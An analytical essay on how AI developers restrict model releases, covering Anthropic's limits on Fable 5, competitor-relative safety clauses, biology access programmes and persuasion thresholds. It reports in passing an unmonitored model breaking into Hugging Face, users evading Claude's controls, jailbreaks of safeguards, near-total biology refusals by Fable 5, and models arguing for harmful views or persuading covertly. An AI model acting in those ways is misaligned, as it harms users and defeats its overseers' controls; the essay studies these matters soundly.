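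Anthropic gave way to the protest almost at once and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would go visibly to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that developers using Fable 5 through their own software would get a reason for any refusal. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would still limit such requests, citing both national security and its ban on building competing models, which it called standard in the industry.

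*Behold Mythos!* compared even the visible limits to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing programs. The comparison is imperfect because Windows does not write the competing program, but it shows how a ban on competition differs from a safety rule. A safety rule would also restrict Anthropic's researchers when they did the same dangerous work, and would not restrict a small rival whose model posed no danger.

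### Permission by comparison

A developer can also use a rival's carelessness to excuse its own. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause on "marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical ability and lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, the clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in that field. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened, judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and "publicly acknowledge" the change. It must also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and give outsiders the information to check this.

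These are real conditions, and some critics made the clause sound looser than it is. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguard requirements but not drop them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone".

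A less noticeable part of the same framework may matter more. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to this routine judgement, so the group could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without OpenAI announcing any change in its requirements.

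The clause was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra under the April 2025 framework, and it probably still is. OpenAI may soon change or drop it, because the company had said two weeks before the rating that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not publicly rely on the clause to release Astra, because it said the model's safeguards met the ordinary standard.

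Other companies have similar provisions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks measured risk against competitors' models, some explicitly and others by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model might never reach it if a rival's model could do the same harm. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It promised that it would then also press for US regulation. Under Anthropic's current policy, its board and Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on such comparisons.

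A good argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards protect few people once criminals can download an equally capable model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But Williams and colleagues point out that some harms grow with the number of users. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same will reach more patients. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

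Two companies that follow OpenAI's conditions honestly can still lower each other's standards, because neither can see all of the other's safeguards. A company can test a rival's model and count the refusals, but it may miss the monitoring that catches abusers afterwards.

Suppose companies A and B each stop 90% of dangerous requests. Each underestimates the other's figure by 10 percentage points and is willing to lower its own figure to 2 points above its estimate.

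| Company that moves | Rival's true figure | Company's estimate of it | Company's new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| B | 82% | 72% | 74% |
| A | 74% | 64% | 66% |
| B | 66% | 56% | 58% |

Each time a company moves, it sincerely believes it will remain the more careful of the two. Yet after four moves, A lets through more than three times as many dangerous requests as at the start, and B more than four times as many. Each new figure is 8 points below the rival's because the error is 10 points and the margin is only 2. The decline stops only if the margin is at least as large as the error, so a company that keeps such a clause should either stay well above its estimate of its rivals or ask an outside tester to measure both models.

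Public acknowledgement would help outsiders notice the decline but could also speed it up. When A announces that it has lowered its safeguards, B has the evidence it needs to use its own clause.

PC Gamer reported that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it warned that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one company stopped alone. Clauses that tie one company's safeguards to another's make this more likely. Companies can resist this pressure, though. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower comparison for security.

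### Claiming the freedom without the caution

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview set an example of restraint, but also of a company deciding for itself. A rival could follow only the second example. It could claim the right to rely on its own judgement because Anthropic had done so, beyond anything Anthropic's written rules required, and then judge that a dangerous model was ready for sale.

OpenAI gave an early example of how easily a company can judge in its own favour. Fortune reported that it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. This was a year before Mythos Preview, so OpenAI was not citing Anthropic's example, and GPT-4.1 may have added little danger. But OpenAI itself made the judgement that excused it from publishing the evidence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised companies for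 using technical definitions of "frontier" in this way and said that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

Safety frameworks leave plenty of room for such judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most used discretionary language about when a company would pause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that outsiders had done little to assess whether developers followed their frameworks, partly because little information was public and no standard external audit existed. A company that decided laxly could therefore point to a framework much like Anthropic's, and few people could show that it had ignored its own rules.

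Politicians can use the precedent too. Trump's praise for the companies that signed the White House accord gave careful and careless signatories the same credit. Even a company that has never withheld a model could cite a competitor's restraint to argue that the industry does not need a regulator. Anthropic cannot prevent this, but it can weaken the argument by asking for binding rules itself.

### How to tell sincere restraint from pretence

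Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motives in what it gave up and what it allowed others to check. A measure that takes substantial resources is stronger evidence than an announcement of danger, because a company that only wanted attention would usually avoid such a measure. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for some of its most important training runs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Even this is imperfect evidence of foresight, since OpenAI required the monitoring only after an unmonitored model had broken into Hugging Face.

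Four other tests help when the cost is uncertain. The company should publish its evidence, let outsiders confirm it, apply the same rules to customers, rivals and itself, and say when the restriction will end. If it cannot give a date, it can name a condition for lifting the restriction that outsiders would recognise. Anthropic did much better on these tests with Mythos Preview than with Fable 5's original limits on AI research.

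| Test | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Anthropic | About two months of general sales, partly offset by publicity and paying partners | Little, as the limits affected 0.03% of traffic and slowed rivals |
| Published evidence | Detailed test results, though most of the flaws were still secret | The system card gave a reason, but users received no notice |
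| Outside confirmation | AISI and Mozilla confirmed a large improvement | Users could not tell when the limits applied |
| Equal rules | Partners could use the model only for security work, but Anthropic alone chose them | Anthropic's own researchers could still use the model for such work |
| End | No date, but Anthropic said it would first test safeguards on a weaker model | The ban on competing models has no link to any level of danger |

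Mythos Preview passes most of these tests. It is weakest on equal treatment, because unsuccessful applicants could not check why Anthropic had preferred someone else. The end of the restriction counts strongly in Anthropic's favour, since a company mainly selling exclusivity would have had little reason to put a better and cheaper model on general sale nine weeks later.

Fable 5's hidden limits fail nearly all of them, so outsiders had no good reason to accept the restriction on trust, even from a company that had behaved well two months earlier. These failures do not prove that Anthropic invented the danger, because a company can sincerely hold a belief that is also profitable.

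Making the limits visible fixed part of the problem. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November treats the company and its competitors more equally, because it also restricts Anthropic's own research. If Anthropic kept that wait and let an outside auditor confirm it, its limits on other people's AI research would look much less like protection from competitors.

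## Extending the precedent to biology

Fable 5's limits on AI research were hidden at first, but users who asked about biology soon noticed its limits there. When Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, filters sent almost every biology question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals reported that these included routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. Anthropic sold the model to everyone but withheld one of its abilities, for much the same reason it had restricted Mythos Preview. Parts of that reasoning are stronger for biology than for hacking, but one important part hardly applies to biology.

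### How biology differs from hacking

The restriction on Mythos Preview gave large software makers a head start, and a browser maker can get a repair to its users within a week. Protecting people from a new disease takes far longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. No one had developed a vaccine against a new disease so quickly, yet by the end of the year countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths.

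A head start is also less useful in biology. Defenders with a hacking model can look for the flaws an attacker would find, and fix them. A vaccine maker with early access to a biology model doesn't know which disease to prepare for, and can't vaccinate everyone against hundreds of possible ones. Governments could stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor sewage for new diseases, but this takes years and depends more on public money than on an AI model. A restriction in biology therefore protects people mainly by keeping the model's abilities away from attackers. A developer can promise to lift a restriction on a hacking model once software makers have fixed the worst flaws, but a restriction on a biology model has no obvious end point.

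The danger of a biology model is also harder to measure. Anthropic could show that Mythos Preview was able to take over a FreeBSD server by letting it do so on an isolated machine. No responsible researcher would ask a novice to make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a chatbot helped. Testers instead use exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work, and have to guess how much the results reveal about a real attack. Outsiders are therefore less able to prove that a developer has been too relaxed or too cautious.

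Mistakes also last longer in biology than in cybersecurity. A software exploit loses most of its value once people have installed the patch, whereas a method for making a pathogen works for as long as people are vulnerable to that pathogen. If someone uses a jailbreak to get such a method from a model, closing their account achieves very little.

Defenders do have some advantages in biology. A hacker can run an exploit minutes after receiving it, but a person with biological instructions still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can also check their customers' requests. Ransomware makes money, while an epidemic could easily reach the people who started it, so fewer people have a motive to start one.

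On balance, developers have more reason to be careful before releasing a biology model than a hacking model, because they can't undo a mistake. But they have less reason to release the biology model first to a few chosen partners and then, a few months later, to everyone.

### The evidence behind the thresholds

Developers restricted biology well before they restricted hacking. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed them, but its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was well below a set threshold. That threshold covered helping people with basic technical training to pursue chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

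Anthropic had tested Opus 4 with virology questions, probing by experts and a small trial. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan is still far from having a weapon. But the difference was large enough that Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

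The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, which get past all of a model's safeguards at once. A researcher who had found one by the time of the release received $25,000, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems, so that stealing the model's weights, a large file, would take longer.

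OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer on a person's behalf. It was the first product the company treated as High in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. The rating was routine a year later, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied it to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest.

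The evidence of danger had grown by then. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model scored higher on three of four knowledge tests than any SecureBio had tested before, and was also very good at practical computer work such as designing proteins. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) went further than the company had with Opus 4, saying that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex tasks and could give an attacker "significant uplift", meaning abilities the attacker could not find elsewhere.

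Test scores alone are weak support for such a claim, though some tests are much better evidence than others. Epoch AI considers a virology test of unwritten practical know-how substantially more informative about real danger than tests drawn from textbooks and published papers. But models do well on that kind of test too. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers who then tested whether this knowledge helps in a real laboratory.

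### How much models help novices

That trial ran from June to August 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes how the organisation recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

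The models made no clear difference to the main result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of the people with models completed the core tasks (about four people), compared with 6.6% of those without (about five). With so few successes, the trial would probably have found no significant difference even if the models had doubled the completion rate.

The results also suggested a modest benefit. The group with models did better on 16 of 17 parts of the work, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people did all the parts. A further statistical analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress through the intermediate steps.

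Models made a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several sets of questions relevant to biological misuse. Despite the models' safeguards, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

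The two studies are compatible. By mid-2025, models could give a novice much of an expert's knowledge but little of an expert's laboratory skill. A threshold based on exam questions would therefore tend to trigger too early. One that required laboratory proof might trigger too late, because Active Site's results came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and developers had released better models in the meantime. Developers have to make release decisions before anyone can run such a trial on a new model. This is a good reason for precaution, but they should be open to revising their precautions when the laboratory evidence arrives.

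It may also be better to study trained biologists than novices, because they already have the practical skill and may need only the knowledge that models are good at supplying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some in biology. The people involved were scientists. They had evaded the controls that keep users in certain regions off Claude and disguised the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

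Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries. "We do not assert that they intended harm", it said, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The bans seem reasonable, since the scientists had deceived the company about where they were and what they were doing. But Anthropic could not tell whether it had stopped a weapons programme or secretive but legitimate research. A company that sees only a user's messages will often be unable to tell the difference.

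### What the restrictions cost researchers

The potential benefits are large, although most are still some way off. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) notes that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from choosing a target to US approval. The company built GPT-Rosalind to speed up the early stages, when scientists review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments, and was working with companies such as Amgen and Moderna to apply it. As of April 2026, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had passed the last stage of clinical trials, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). A few months without the best model therefore sets medicine back less than enthusiasts suggest, but a restriction with no end date could set it back a great deal. Anthropic also has a stake in this. Its *Early progress on accelerating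 drug development with Claude* (2026) describes work with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and the company's own search for treatments for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

For its first two months, Fable 5 was almost useless to biologists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on questions about biology and hacking. Anthropic had expected biologists to complain, but it released the model anyway so that everyone else could start work, because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

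In August Anthropic retrained the filters, which reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients could now ask about their test results and students about their coursework. The filters still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, because harmful and useful research in these fields can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Later that month Anthropic offered free or cheap subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, but those in biology and chemistry still could not use Fable for their professional work.

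Researchers who need more access have to apply for it. In 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some manually vetted users from Opus 4's filters. Both companies now run formal programmes for this.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing research with a clear public benefit, with controls against misuse; at first only business customers in the US, since September 2026 worldwide | A specialised model for biology and drug discovery |
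| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's main models for approved biological work |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Professionals in the life sciences | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters |

OpenAI had good reason to be selective with GPT-Rosalind. In a test on unpublished RNA sequences, the model's best of ten attempts at predicting what a sequence does beat more than 95% of human experts' past scores. But the conditions for access favour established institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse and a named person in charge of monitoring, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A two-person startup or a small university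 in a poor country may lack the systems that a pharmaceutical company already has, and an independent researcher has no institution to apply through.

Refused applicants have few options. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the GPT-Rosalind preview, told them only that they might be eligible later. OpenAI can also suspend an approved organisation in the biology programme "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and the terms mention no appeal. A Fable user whose question sets off the filter can reword it or send it to a weaker model. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests even when it blocks them before the model has answered. It says false alarms are rarest in the categories where it does this, but a biologist whose request is blocked by mistake is still charged.

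The essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that Anthropic makes strong public statements about biological risk on poor evidence, and that this could provoke regulation that holds back new treatments for decades. The criticism of the evidence is partly fair, because outsiders can check much less of the evidence on biology than they could for hacking. But the essay's remedy would be more convincing if mistakes were reversible. Anthropic's August update also shows that a developer can remove most of the inconvenience to ordinary users without lifting restrictions on the most dangerous fields.

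Security professionals apply for access in much the same way, through the programme described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The two fields have nearly the same system, but for different reasons. A security applicant who is refused may eventually be able to buy something equivalent elsewhere. A refusal matters much more in biology if every developer restricts access permanently.

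### The bird flu papers

Biologists have argued over a similar decision. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, and which mutations health officials should watch for. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

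That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The panel could not forbid publication. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

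The panel's plan depended on giving the missing details to people who needed them, such as scientists in countries where the virus was circulating. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the details secret afterwards. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February concluded that full publication, after a delay, would be better. In March the panel reviewed revised papers and new information and changed its mind, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing, and granted one in April. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

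The review arguably came too late, since the teams had already made the viruses and Fouchier had described the results at a conference. A review of an AI model just before its release has the same weakness, because the company has already trained the model and may be using it. But the outside panel improved the decision. It made the researchers explain their work better and it voted, and the public learned that a third of the panel's members still objected to one of the papers. OpenAI published nothing comparable about its advisory group's view of Astra.

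The journals in the dispute also had no workable way to share the details with only some people, so they had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details even from scientists who could have used them to protect people.

### Letting an outside body control access

Thirteen years later, a group led by Microsoft researchers found a way around this problem. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software no longer reliably recognised them. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they could not say how many would have functioned.

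The researchers handled the weakness much as security researchers handle a software flaw. *The Paraphrase Project* lists their first technical report, dated October 2023, and the paper appeared in *Science* two years later. In between, they worked with the makers of the screening software on patches that greatly improved detection. The head start helped because the weak point was software. Developers who restrict a biology model should look for similar cases, because that is where giving defenders early access does the most good.

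The paper still contained data and methods that could help someone evade the checks. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the researchers handed control of this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. IBBIS runs the kind of system that the journals lacked in 2012. Scientists who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The scheme sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive any. The material can be opened to everyone if the danger passes, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

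One of IBBIS's staff co-wrote the paper, so IBBIS was not a complete outsider, but it has no product to sell to the applicants and no reason to favour Microsoft's customers. A similar body for AI models could apply one set of criteria to several developers, so scientists would not have to prove the same things to each company. It could employ people who know what a normal virology project looks like and hear appeals, which neither OpenAI's advisory group nor Anthropic's filters can do.

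Managing access to a model would be much harder than managing access to one paper's data. IBBIS can judge a request once and send a file, but a scientist may ask a model thousands of questions that no committee could have foreseen. The outside body would have to decide who gets access, while the developer monitored the model's use and reported problems to that body.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a way to handle larger numbers of users, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, and developers would rely more on knowing and monitoring their users than on inspecting each request. Feldman and colleagues argue that content filters suit biology badly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. Their proposal would help most scientists at universities and hospitals. It would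 do little about a government weapons programme, because the programme's institute would vouch for its own staff, so someone would also have to vet the institutions.

A government could do that vetting better than a company, because it has intelligence about foreign laboratories and can inspect those at home. Anthropic set up its access programme for biologists in partnership with the US government. But a government might refuse scientists for reasons of trade or diplomacy. It would be better for governments to warn an independent body about particular institutions, and for that body to decide, give its reasons and hear appeals. Appeals matter more in biology than in hacking, because a biologist who loses access can't count on a later general release.

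## Extending the precedent to persuasion

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared deceptive text. Models have since become far better at changing people's minds, yet none of the restrictions of 2026 concerned persuasion. One reason is that the method developers applied to the risk of hacking hardly works for persuasion.

A persuasive model does harm by changing what people believe, so a head start would give defenders no flaw to repair. People have to be open to persuasion to learn anything. A doctor who persuades a patient to take a medicine uses the same ability as a swindler. Fortune noted that researchers at Cornell and MIT found chatbots were good at getting people to question conspiracy theories. Almost everyone agrees that a stranger should not take over a hospital's server, but people agree much less about whether a changed vote is a harm, and their answer often depends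 on which way the vote went.

### How OpenAI tested for persuasion and then stopped

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI could release a model only if the company rated the remaining risk in each category medium or lower.

In February 2025 OpenAI applied these rules to deep research, a model that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated its persuasion risk as medium. For the main test, OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and had its models write replies. Human evaluators then rated how persuasive these replies and real ones from the forum looked. The models' replies beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80% to 90% of the time. OpenAI set the threshold for performance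 far above people at more than 95%, and noted that its models did not yet reach it. The test was weak because nobody checked whether the replies changed anyone's mind. In two other tests the model tried to manipulate GPT-4o, but the response of another model is poor evidence about people.

OpenAI also argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign. That was true of the product at the time, but speed and price change quickly. The company admitted that its tests missed much of what matters in practice, such as repeated exposure and emotional reliance, and said it was rethinking its approach.

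At first, outside developers could not build deep research into their own products. Press reports said that OpenAI was withholding the model from them while it worked out how to assess persuasion. OpenAI then said that it had worded its document badly and that its work on persuasion was unrelated to developer access, and the card it now publishes does not link the two. The company later gave developers access to two deep research models, and *Deep research*, OpenAI's programming guide, explains how to use them. The episode is therefore doubtful evidence that OpenAI withheld a model over persuasion. The reported worry was still reasonable, because developer access lets one program hold thousands of conversations at once.

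On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, writing that it did not meet the criteria for a tracked risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that such a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible without advanced AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so swinging an election might not count. Propaganda is also much older than AI, so persuasion may not be "net new". OpenAI thus excluded persuasion because of these definitions, without a test showing that it was safe.

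OpenAI chose to handle the risk instead through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level", and said it supported laws and standards for labelling where content comes from. Such labels can help people recognise a fake photograph, but they do little about a persuasive chatbot, because its users already know that the words come from a machine.

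Critics objected to both the decision and its timing. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, said it ignored children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that persuasion was no longer even among the risks OpenAI promised to research.

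An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Fortune, defended the change on the grounds that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than weapons or hacking. Later experiments have largely supported the claim that it is hard to test. But a risk that is hard to measure is a natural subject for research, so these arguments do not explain why OpenAI also left persuasion off its research list.

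### What the frameworks say now

Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's documents because of European law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess, so OpenAI's legal compliance framework covers influence operations and election interference. The framework defines three tiers of danger for hacking and for weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Because there is no tier for a model to reach, the manipulation section gives OpenAI no particular reason to delay a release.

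None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers persuasion. But in September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

Outsiders cannot tell from a written threshold how a model behaves, however. The research group FAR.AI asked models to persuade users of plainly harmful things, and reported the results in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever refused, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried only 35% of the time. Google thus had the most compliant model of the three companies, even though its rule on manipulation was the most explicit. The test counted attempts and did not measure whether they would have worked.

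### How persuasive the models are

Much of the best evidence comes from three sets of experiments by overlapping teams, most of whose members work at AISI or British universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model without special training, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Roughly two-fifths of that effect remained a month later.

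The models were most persuasive when they gave people many facts, or claims that sounded factual. Instructing them to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Making a model ten times larger added about 1.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

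Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. Fact-checkers, mostly automated, rated 78% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o accurate under other instructions, but only 62% when it was told to argue using facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Yet the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without persuading more people. Falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing so many claims so fast. *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025) describes another experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at leading others to both correct and false answers.

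*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with about 14 for the models. Coaching made no statistically clear difference for the 43 debaters who practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

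The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Participants' sense that a partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

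Models can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 people and found that a conversation with a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing takes little effort, and the participants were paid to talk. The payment is a problem for all three sets of experiments, because a campaign cannot usually pay voters to spend ten minutes with its chatbot.

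Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

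The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the hidden persuasion, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who encountered it more often were no more persuaded. Users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. A company could push harder or train its model to persuade, but the company would probably be easier to catch.

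### Trying to write a threshold

A safety framework could define a model as dangerously persuasive if one conversation with it moves average opinion by at least 10 points in a controlled trial. This threshold is clear, and testers could measure a model against it in a few weeks. The table applies the threshold to results from the first two sets of experiments, which used different issues and are only roughly comparable.

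| Persuader | Average shift in points | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | No |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | No |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | No |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | No |
| Models held to human speed and length | About 9.7 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | Yes |
| Models without those limits, 2025–26 | 13.9 | Yes |

The rule would have barred one version of GPT-4o but not another of about the same size. Since the right instruction adds more than two points, whether many models passed would depend on which instructions the testers used. Testers could look for the instructions that make a model most persuasive, as they do when testing for hacking ability, but then most leading models would fail. A developer would have to withdraw products that hundreds of millions of people already use, or raise the threshold until no model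 crossed it.

A bigger difficulty is that the threshold measures the effect on each person and ignores how many people a campaign reaches. The number of votes it moves is

votes moved = N × r × d

where N is the number of voters, r is the share the campaign reaches and d is the shift among those it reaches. Suppose 10 million people vote and one side is due to win by 100,000 votes. Slightly more than 50,000 people would have to switch sides. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved support on a yes-or-no question by 21 percentage points, so a campaign that did as well would need such conversations with about 240,000 voters. The hidden persuasion moved support by about 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. At that rate a company would have to reach 5 million. A popular chatbot might have that many users in the country, while few campaigns could get 240,000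 people to sit through an argument. The smaller effect could therefore be the more dangerous one, and a threshold of 10 points would never detect it.

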